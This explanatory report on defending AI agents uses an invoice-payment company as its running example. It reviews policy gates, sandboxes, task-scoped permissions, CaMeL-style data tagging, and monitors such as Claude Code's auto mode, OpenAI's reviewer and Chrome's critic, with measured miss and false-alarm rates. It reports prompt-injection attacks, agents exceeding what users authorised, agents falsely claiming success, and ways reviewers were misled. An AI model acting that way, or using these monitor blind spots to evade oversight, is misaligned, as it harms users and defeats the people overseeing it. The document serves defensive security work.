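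These checks are fast and inexpensive. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 67 microseconds to issue an approval and 80 to verify it. Jing's gate uses no model, while the three prompted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. At that average, checking 10,000 payments a day would cost $2,200, but the most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.

The last layer is the *operating-system sandbox*, which restricts the files and network addresses a running program can reach. The invoice company would give the reader no network access and let the payer connect only to the bank and the company's internal records. If a faulty rule in the gate allows an action it should have blocked, the sandbox may still stop it.

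### How much protection each layer adds

Jing built these steps into a prototype that stood between an agent and a Windows computer, so the actions were file and system operations instead of payments. In 54 of the benchmark's 313 cases, the agent attempts legitimate work. The others contain openly dangerous requests, attempts to get round the rules, misuse of approvals, and deliberately broken parts of the system. Jing compared eight variants, four of which show the main progression. The benchmark includes 117 workable attempts to get round the rules, and attack success is the share of these attempts that the system permitted.

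| Variant | Attack success | Legitimate tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The fall from 30.8% to 7.7% comes entirely from the sandbox, which is the only difference between the two variants. Jing warns that crediting the fall to the division of roles would overstate what the division achieves. Even with a well-designed gate, the invoice company still needs ordinary restrictions on each program's file and network access.

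The sandbox also caused all the denials of legitimate work. Jing traces them to a temporary folder where the gate allowed work but the sandbox did not, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. Better configuration could probably prevent many of these denials. The 11.1% figure represents only 6 of 54 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave, so it is less reliable than it looks. When Jing ran 94 of the attempts in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable test, and 5 of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. That rate is close to the model's, but the five attempts the model had predicted would succeed among the 94 were all different ones. One real success deleted a file outside the permitted area without any error message. A comparison of the same 88 attempts with and without the sandbox is more convincing. Removing the sandbox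 turned 45 refusals into executions and no executions into refusals.

The table also leaves out the 74 openly dangerous requests. The 23.0% "false allow" rate that Jing reports for the version with a sandbox appears to include them, and it again counts asking a person as permission. So the design still depends a good deal on whoever answers the questions.

The tests uncovered four faults that Jing's review of the design had missed. One made the gate reject every request of two kinds, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken. Another lost log entries when several processes wrote at once. A company that only reads its gate's code could easily miss faults like these.

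One person designed both the system and the benchmark, and ran everything on a single machine. Each test starts from a pre-written action, so the results don't show how often a working agent would propose such an action. Jing excluded colluding agents and attacks through outside software suppliers. The tests also used different samples of cases for the prompted models and the gate, so the comparison between them is rough. These limits still seem unlikely to explain the gap between a prompt that let through nearly 95% of attempts to get round the rules and a gate with a sandbox that let through 7.7%, but the invoice company's own rate will probably differ.

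### Permissions that depend on the task

A fixed permission table suits components that do the same job 10,000 times a day better than it suits a clerk's general assistant. Over a month, the assistant might need to read contracts, query purchase orders and email suppliers, but a request for last month's total needs only one of these permissions. If the assistant always holds all three, instructions in a malicious contract can make it misuse permissions the task doesn't need.

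*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a way to grant permissions for each task. A permission has to pass three filters. The *role ceiling* lists every permission that an agent in a given department may ever hold. The *task classifier*, a small language model, reads the task description before the agent starts and predicts which permissions the task needs. The *forbidden combinations* filter then removes one of two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy authorises that department to use both.

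The tests used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight of all 15 each filter removed. On 100 tasks that the classifier had not seen in training, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, and the filter for forbidden combinations removed nothing more.

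The classifier has 355 million parameters and took about 14 minutes to train. Overall it matched Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, but at the settings Noyan used for the comparison, it granted an unnecessary permission on 23% of tasks, compared with 42% for Haiku, and withheld a necessary one on 21%, compared with 11%. Noyan argues that the classifier will not have to improve as agents do, because it judges only the user's request and not the agent's behaviour.

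The 84.4% figure overstates how well the system works because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the role ceiling and classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. No setting met both of the conditions for deployment that Noyan had set before running the experiments: fewer than 10% of tasks lacking a needed permission, and a precision of at least 0.90 (here, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 types).

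Noyan also tested the forbidden combinations without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. Forbidding them reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks, mostly because the rule was applied before the tasks ran. A department's ceiling might include both database access and web requests, so the rule removed web requests from every task, even those that never opened the database. A system could instead block a web request only when the agent sending it has already read the database. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions, so this should allow nearly all of them to run, but Noyan has not tested it.

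All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study measures how much access an attacker would find, not how often an attack would succeed. The classifier also grants too much access if someone has tampered with the task description, so the invoice company would have to take the description from the clerk's request, never from an email or anything the reader produced.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

Permission to make bank transfers does not determine which accounts may receive the money. In the attack with white text on a white page, the transfer would be ordinary except that the attacker supplied the account number. To stop the payment, the system has to track where that number came from. Security researchers have long studied components that outsiders trick into using their authority in this way.

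CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such tracking to a combination of the dual model and code-then-execute patterns. A special interpreter runs the program that the privileged model writes. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks these records against that tool's policy.

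Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL-style assistant to pay an invoice from supplier 4471. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the amount, looks up the account number in the supplier file and requests a transfer. The amount carries the tag "supplier email" and the account number the tag "supplier file". The company's transfer policy could accept an amount from an email up to the purchase order total, but an account number only from the supplier file. The interpreter would then refuse a transfer to an account number taken from the email, however plausible the number looked.

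The same tags also protect secrets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule that a tool may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it. The tag on a supplier's purchase order might list only that supplier and the company's staff as permitted readers, so the interpreter would block any email of the order's prices to a competitor.

When a program combines data, the result must keep the tags of every input. If the program adds a delivery charge from an email to a price from a purchase order, the total must carry both tags, since either source could have made it wrong. Ordinary code can track tags exactly, since each step shows which values went in. In a language model, anything in the input may have influenced any part of the output, so the safe choice is to give the output every tag from the input. After a few emails, the agent may then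 no longer have permission to do anything useful. CaMeL limits the problem by storing untrusted values in variables that the planning model never reads.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests tags that estimate how much of each source a model's output contains. It also proposes looser rules for sources that can prove their identity, such as technical documentation with a valid digital signature. Estimates would allow more legitimate work but lose the certainty that makes tracking attractive. Signatures seem more promising for the invoice company, since its regular suppliers could sign their invoices.

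Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a simpler form of tracking, in which the policy marks certain fields as untrusted and the gate refuses a payment if only untrusted text supports the recipient. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes 949 attacks on agents doing banking, travel and office work. The attack success rate fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the attack success rate again fell to zero with GPT-5.4, but was still 8.6% with GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only required the agent to write something, which a gate on tools does not check. The others used a value or field that the policy had not marked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so small differences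 may be due to chance.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a design closer to CaMeL, with a similar split between a trusted agent and one that handles untrusted text. No attacks succeeded on either of its two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 27.8% to 55.7%, so the protected agents still fell well short of doing every task safely.

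*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes permissions, which limit the tools an agent can use at all, from tracking where data came from, which helps to decide whether a particular use should go ahead. CaMeL also depends on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool, which *SPA* identifies as a weakness. If someone at the invoice company marks the whole mailbox as a trusted source, the interpreter will approve payments to thieves.

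### Least privilege and least agency

A component can have very few permissions and still make important decisions. The proposer can only read forms and purchase orders and add proposals. But it decides which purchase order an invoice belongs to and whether a partial delivery justifies a partial payment. It could get any of these decisions wrong without exceeding its permissions.

*Least agency* is the rule that limits such decisions. OWASP uses the term in connection with its list of the main risks of AI agents, announced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ElBendary's *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) defines it more precisely, as covering what an agent may decide, how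 a decision must be verified before it takes effect, and who verifies it. Least privilege, by contrast, governs what the agent can reach, and ElBendary points out that a system can satisfy it without limiting agency.

The company could apply least agency to the proposer without changing the permission table. It could let the proposer suggest a payment only when exactly one open purchase order fits the invoice. If two orders fit, the clerk would choose. Partial payments would always go to the clerk, and plain code would sort the invoices by due date.

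ElBendary arranges the work in four steps: propose, verify, act, verify. One verifier checks the conditions for an action before it happens, and another checks the result afterwards. Ordinary code, not a language model, must check structure, such as whether a form has the right fields. Models may look for problems of meaning, such as a suspicious explanation for an unusual charge, but can only flag them. ElBendary supports the design with reasoning and a case study on screening résumés, which are weaker evidence than an attack test.

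Limiting agency leaves more decisions to people. If 3% of the company's invoices fit more than one order, the clerk has 300 extra decisions to make every day. A tired clerk may begin to approve these invoices without looking, and then nobody is making the decision that the company took away from the proposer.

### The difficulty of writing a policy in advance

All these methods depend on somebody knowing what the agent should be allowed to do. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is difficult for a general-purpose agent. A phone app has a known purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's purpose depends on each request. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project, it should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the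 agent needs different permissions. By then it has read a page that outsiders can write on, so the system can't safely rely on the agent to determine which permissions it now needs. Clearing the agent's memory would be safe, but would discard useful context.

They raise two further problems. The first is that an agent working through a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and rules about clicks are no use for controlling payments. One system they describe instead checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, which show what the clicks will do. The second is that agents sometimes ought to follow instructions they find while working. For example, an agent that reads a tool's manual has to change its behaviour, but no simple rule distinguishes the manual from a malicious page that resembles one.

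One response is to have a model write the policy for each task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their own hand-written policies with Progent, in which the model that runs the agent also writes the rules. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent and 78.4% under the hand-written policies. Progent's rules often allowed only the values that the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls. However, the people who wrote the policies by hand had descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. The result shows that careful people can write good rules for known work, but it doesn't answer the objection about unknown work.

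If the rules are written in a formal language, a program can search them for mistakes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao checked a customer-service policy with eight permissions this way and found that no agent could ever obtain the permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. Such a check can find contradictions and dangerous combinations, but it can't detect whether the company has trusted the wrong source.

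The objection is right about general-purpose agents, and nothing in these studies overcomes it. It applies much less to the invoice assistant, because dividing the work also divides the policy. The payer's policy has to cover only one action, and the reader's only has to cover filling in one form, so nobody has to foresee everything a finance assistant might do. Some requests will still fall outside the rules, such as an urgent payment to a supplier not yet in the supplier file. The gate will refuse that payment until a member of staff adds the supplier.

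## Building a monitor that can read but not act

A forged invoice may pass all of the policy gate's rules if it has the right amount and matches a real purchase order. The invoice company's monitor is meant to catch some of these forgeries. It will often be wrong, and attackers may learn to fool it, so the designer has to limit what the monitor can do when it makes a mistake.

### Four grades of power

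A monitor is read-only if it meets three conditions:

- It cannot change anything that another component uses, except by adding alarms to a queue and entries to the log.
- Its reading has no side effects.
- It cannot change its own rules, its alarm threshold or its record of normal behaviour.

The second condition is easy to break by accident. A monitor that opens the links in an invoice sends a request to each address, and the request can carry private data to the site's owner.

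Monitors differ in how much they can do about what they find.

| Grade | What the monitor can do | Example | Harm if the monitor is wrong or hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Add an entry for later reading | Note a supplier's second bill of the day | Misleading records |
| Alert | Notify someone | Put the proposal in the clerk's queue | Wasted time and late payments |
| Veto | Stop an action | Refuse the payment | Useful work stops |
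| Act | Change something itself | Recall a bank transfer | Anything its permissions allow |

Only the first two grades are read-only. A monitor that can recall transfers needs access to the bank, and it also reads more of the system than the payer does. Giving this monitor bank access would bring the company close to recreating the single agent it had divided.

Many deployed monitors can block an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

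A read-only monitor can still cause harm through the way others respond to its alarms. In the invoice company, the gate holds any proposal with an alarm until the clerk has decided, so a false alarm on a Friday evening could leave an honest supplier unpaid until Monday. A competitor who knew that two bills in one day set off an alarm could delay the supplier's payments by sending a fake second bill whenever the real one was due. If a malicious invoice hijacks the monitor, a free-text alarm also lets the attacker write to the clerk, so the monitor should send only a proposal number and a reason from a fixed list.

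Some alerts go to the agent instead of a person. Claude Code's auto mode includes a separate probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. The probe doesn't block anything, but by design its warning changes what the agent does next.

A monitor with a veto can do harm even though it can only prevent actions. A faulty one could stop all 10,000 payments, and a hijacked one could refuse every payment to a particular supplier. A veto can also steer an agent that keeps trying alternatives. For example, a hijacked monitor that checks a coding agent's choice of software library could refuse every library except a malicious one.

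One remedy is to let a person overrule the veto. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, describes a command that lets the user approve one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused. The reviewer receives the approval but can still refuse if the policy forbids users to override that kind of decision. The invoice company doesn't need this command, because its monitor has no veto and the clerk can already release a held payment.

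### What the monitor reads

A monitor could read metadata about an action, the full content behind it, or the agent's own explanation.

| Input | Main blind spot | Exposure to injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as the tool, recipient and amount | Whether the underlying document is genuine | Low if the fields are narrow |
| Full content, such as emails and web pages | Intentions that leave no trace in the text | High |
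| The agent's stated reasoning | Anything the agent leaves out | Indirect, because a hijacked agent can argue its case |

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the commands the agent wants to run. The system removes tool results, where hostile text usually enters, and everything the agent has written to explain itself. If those explanations stayed in, the agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept it. If a file tells the agent to post the user's secret keys to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask for that.

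Because the classifier does not see tool results, it cannot always distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier has no way to check where the name came from. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

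OpenAI's reviewer reads more. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. Reading more should help it tell a real job name from an invented one, but also exposes it to hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved.

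One outside test doesn't settle which choice is better, because most of the gap it found comes from the agents, not the monitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. With these safeguards off, the rate was already only 0.09% for the Claude models, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore cut its own agent's rate by more than two thirds, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

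Reading the agent's reasoning can reveal a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless. This method fails when the agent conceals the plan, but a monitor that checks actions may still catch the resulting action. Anthropic therefore regards the two methods as complementary.

The invoice company's monitor reads no emails, so a hidden instruction could reach it only through a narrow field such as the invoice number. But this also means the monitor cannot notice a slightly wrong letterhead. If the company wants letterheads checked, it should use a second monitor instead of giving this one more access.

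### When the monitor runs

A monitor that runs before each action can prevent harm, but it delays the work and evaluates each action without information about what follows. A monitor that runs afterwards can examine a whole day's activity, but by then a bad payment may already have gone through. The choice usually depends on whether the action can be undone. A check on a bank transfer has to happen before the transfer, while a check on a form can wait until someone proposes a payment based on it.

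Anthropic uses much the same reasoning. Claude Code can search and read files without a check, and it can edit files inside the user's project because version control lets the user inspect and undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier first. OpenAI's reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without review, or make a request that appears harmless.

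Work that passes between agents needs a check at both ends. When Claude Code gives part of a task to a second agent, the instruction appears to that agent as a user request, so a monitor reading only the second agent's record would treat everything in the instruction as authorised. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode therefore compares the instruction with what the user said before the handover. When the work comes back, it checks the second agent's full history in case something the agent read has hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

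The invoice company can get some of the benefits of both timings by sending its payments in one batch at four o'clock. Suppose the clerk must approve anything over 1,000 euros, and a thief submits ten invoices for 900 euros each. A monitor that checks each proposal separately has no grounds to flag any of them. Before the batch goes out, the same monitor can add up the day's proposals for each supplier and flag the 9,000 euro total. The drawback is that suppliers wait a few hours longer for their money.

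### How the monitor decides

The oldest methods come from intrusion detection, which searches a computer's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, which looks for patterns somebody has defined as bad.

A fixed rule is easy to run and explain, but it misses whatever its author did not think of. In a US military evaluation that Axelsson discusses, the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply for attacks that were new to them. An anomaly detector can catch new kinds of attack, including an insider's misuse of legitimate access, but an attacker can slowly train it to treat bad behaviour as normal. For example, a supplier could raise its bills by 3% a month until the detector treats double the original price as ordinary. The company could limit this by comparing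 bills with a baseline that a person has approved, instead of one that updates automatically.

A language-model verifier can judge questions of meaning that are hard to write as rules. When a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Whether the request covered this depends on what the user probably meant. These are also the cases that models get wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Attempts to fix this by rewriting the prompt did more harm than good.

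Anthropic's classifier works in two stages to save money and reduce false alarms. The first stage gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real unauthorised ones. Only flagged actions go to the second stage, where the same model reasons before answering. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the classifier missed 17% of the real unauthorised actions because the second stage cleared some that the first had correctly flagged.

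A simpler monitoring method can work better than a more sophisticated one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect runs in which an agent claimed success but had failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a detector based on the structure of the run caught 72% of the false claims, while the best language-model judge caught 13%. The structural detector was also more than 3,000 times faster, though half of its alarms were false. A judge may do better when the evidence is in the text, but this result is a good reason to try the simpler method first.

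The invoice monitor probably does not need a language model. Its input is a few short fields and a payment history, so rules and a baseline can use nearly all of it.

### Who answers, and what happens when the monitor is down

When auto mode refuses an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks a person, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended. OpenAI's reviewer interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

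This works well for programming, where there is usually another legitimate way to do the task. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 of which stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of these cases and asked the user in the other 3.

The invoice company should send its alarms to the clerk, not the proposer. An invoice usually has one correct amount and one correct purchase order, so a proposer that changes either after learning why an alarm was raised is more likely to be finding a version that passes than correcting a mistake. The clerk needs the original invoice and the power to release or refuse the payment, and has to keep reading the alarms even after weeks when most were false.

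A company can also reserve certain actions for people in advance. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, gives two examples. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built his own reviewer, a small model that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. A manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health set auto mode never to approve messages to other people.

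When a monitor stops working, it also stops raising alarms, which looks the same as having no problems to report. The monitor should therefore add an entry for every proposal it checks, including those it finds nothing wrong with, and the gate should release a payment only once that entry exists. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it gives even an alert-only monitor a kind of veto, because the monitor can now block a payment by failing to respond. If the company spreads its payments evenly over an eight-hour day, a one-hour outage would hold up 1,250 of them.

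While the monitor is down, the company might hold large payments but let small ones through, and have the monitor check those once it is running again. An attacker who can crash the monitor would then expose only the small payments. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports a timeout differently from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. This keeps the agent from searching needlessly for alternatives, but a timeout is not evidence that the action is safe either.

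### Chrome's critic and site lists

Google's design for AI agents in its Chrome browser combines several of these choices. The agent reads web pages, then clicks and types for the user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat, in which hostile text reaches the agent through the pages it reads. The text may come from a malicious site, from an advertisement or other outside content embedded in a page, or from a customer's product review.

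The planning model has to read web pages, so Google treats it as vulnerable despite having trained it to resist known attacks. After the planner chooses an action, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback so the planner can try again, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user. The design draws partly on the dual model pattern and on CaMeL.

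Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a T-shirt, and a hidden instruction on the shop's page sends the agent to the user's bank. The critic can reject this without reading the instruction, because opening a bank account page has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. A seller's lie about the shirt would be much harder for the critic to detect, because adding the shirt to the cart is what the user wanted. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". A hijacked planner might still pass hostile text to the critic if the metadata could hold it.

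Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use. The design has two lists for each session:

- *Read-only* sites are those whose content the model may receive.
- *Read-writable* sites are those where the agent may also click and type.

If someone asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a supermarket, the recipe site belongs on the first list and the supermarket on the second. The agent can pass the ingredients to the supermarket but cannot post anything on the recipe site. The browser does not show the model embedded content from sites on neither list. A separate gating function, which never reads untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The planner cannot add a site without the gating function's approval.

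Before the agent opens a new site, a variant of the critic checks that the site is relevant. Ordinary code also blocks any address the model wrote itself unless it is a known public one, because a made-up address could contain private information.

Parker states that Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list, so that it could see how the limits affected people's tasks. The browser therefore did not yet enforce the difference between a site the agent may read and one it may also use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's August update, again describes the critic, the limits on sites and a visible log of the agent's work, but does not mention whether Chrome has started to track the read-only list.

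Besides the critic and the lists, a classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planner is working, and can stop actions based on a page it flags as hostile. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank's, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. The agent is also supposed to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Google tests these defenses with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 to researchers who break them, but neither post gives a success rate for the attacks. The design is a good example of separating reading from acting, though outsiders cannot tell from it how often the critic is right.

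### Why most alarms are false

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that on an average day 10 of 10,000 payments are harmful, and the invoice monitor flags 90% of the harmful payments and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful payments and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will concern a harmful payment. If the clerk needs five minutes for each alarm, checking them all will take about nine hours a day.

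The general formula is

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here *π* is 0.001. With the detection rate held at 90%, precision depends on the false-alarm rate as follows.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 18% |
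| 0.09% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Catching every harmful payment would raise the monitor's precision only from 8% to 9%, while halving its false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise precision to 15%.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection. He imagined a small network that produced a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that each affected ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. With a detection rate of 70% and the lower false-alarm rate, the share would be about 58%. In published tests, he found that the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, while some signature systems came close to the required rate.

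Those test results are more than 25 years old, and Axelsson chose the number of intrusions himself, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor, including recent ones for AI agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of at least 97% for its detector on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. With a detection rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the share of harmful cases in the test.

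Current language models can have far higher false-alarm rates than the invoice company could tolerate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three models could identify decisions that an agent ought to disclose to its user. On each of three benchmarks, the models judged 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. Without the paper's method, GPT-5.6 Luna detected between 64% and 90% of the cases that warranted disclosure and wrongly flagged between 28% and 88% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 with the paper's method had the lowest false-alarm rate in the comparison, 12%, and detected 76% of the cases that warranted disclosure. For the invoice company, a 12% rate would mean about 1,200 false alarms a day. A payment monitor might do better, because whether a decision warrants disclosure is a vaguer question than whether an invoice is a duplicate, but its false-alarm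 rate would have to be more than 100 times lower for an alarm to be as likely right as wrong.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of sessions that contain 25 actions. In practice, alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect when an agent is about to leak data. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, independent alarms would have affected about 69% of episodes, but 59% were affected. Of the calls the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks. Clustering can make the clerk's work easier, because one change in a supplier's billing system might explain 30 alarms.

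The company can raise precision by sending fewer harmless payments to the monitor. Suppose ordinary code filters out 9,000 payments that match a purchase order, a delivery record and the supplier's usual price. If all 10 harmful payments are among the other 1,000, the same monitor will raise 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones, for a precision of 48%. This estimate is optimistic because the remaining payments are the unusual ones, which will probably raise the false-alarm rate, and because any harmful payment that looks routine will never reach the monitor. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to write narrow rules for common safe commands so that the reviewer has less to examine.

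If the clerk has time to read only 20 alarms a day, the company can also set the threshold to produce about 20. The monitor will then miss more problems, but the clerk will be able to read every alarm.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for monitors that they have deployed, but they counted different things.

| Monitor | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
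| Anthropic's auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% false alarms |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real unauthorised actions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Anthropic's auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 0.9% refused |
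| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic unauthorised actions | 9.7% missed |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure for auto mode because the actions were real, but it is imprecise. With 9 misses out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

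OpenAI's 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if users were right to approve the requests, and some of the reviewer's refusals may have been justified. The share of refusals falls to 0.07% if every action is counted, including those that never left the sandbox. The 0.7% miss rate for injections covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. If destructive deletions and data tampering count too, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. On a separate benchmark, OpenAI's reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer refused any one action in it.

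In one study, paid testers approved or refused an agent's actions, and one prompt in each session showed a planted command that was dangerous and deliberately easy to spot. Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the comparison may understate how well a careful human reviewer would do.

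Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the test, so the improvement was probably not limited to the examples it had studied.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev of an outside test with 128 scenarios, reports a less favourable result. Auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions, or 19.8%. Auto mode never sends some kinds of action to its classifier, which explains some of the misses, but 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that fell within the classifier's tier also got through.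 The scenarios varied in how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were. Another model first judged which actions were authorised, and people checked its judgements. The result suggests that a monitor can perform very badly when the user's request is vague, even if its average on ordinary traffic looks good.

The invoice company cannot assume its monitor would achieve any of these rates. If it matched auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate and 17% miss rate, it would raise about 40 false alarms a day and catch about 8 of the 10 harmful payments, so roughly one alarm in six would be real. False alarms should be easier to reduce for payments than for programming tasks because payments are more uniform, but a thief who studies the company's invoices will also know what a normal one looks like.

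## Combining several monitors and verifiers

A second monitor may catch a forged invoice that the first one missed. How much it helps depends on how the company combines the two monitors' alarms and how often both monitors make the same mistake. Language models share many of their mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

### Four rules for combining alarms

Suppose the invoice company adds a second monitor, and each of the two flags 90% of harmful payments and 1% of harmless ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

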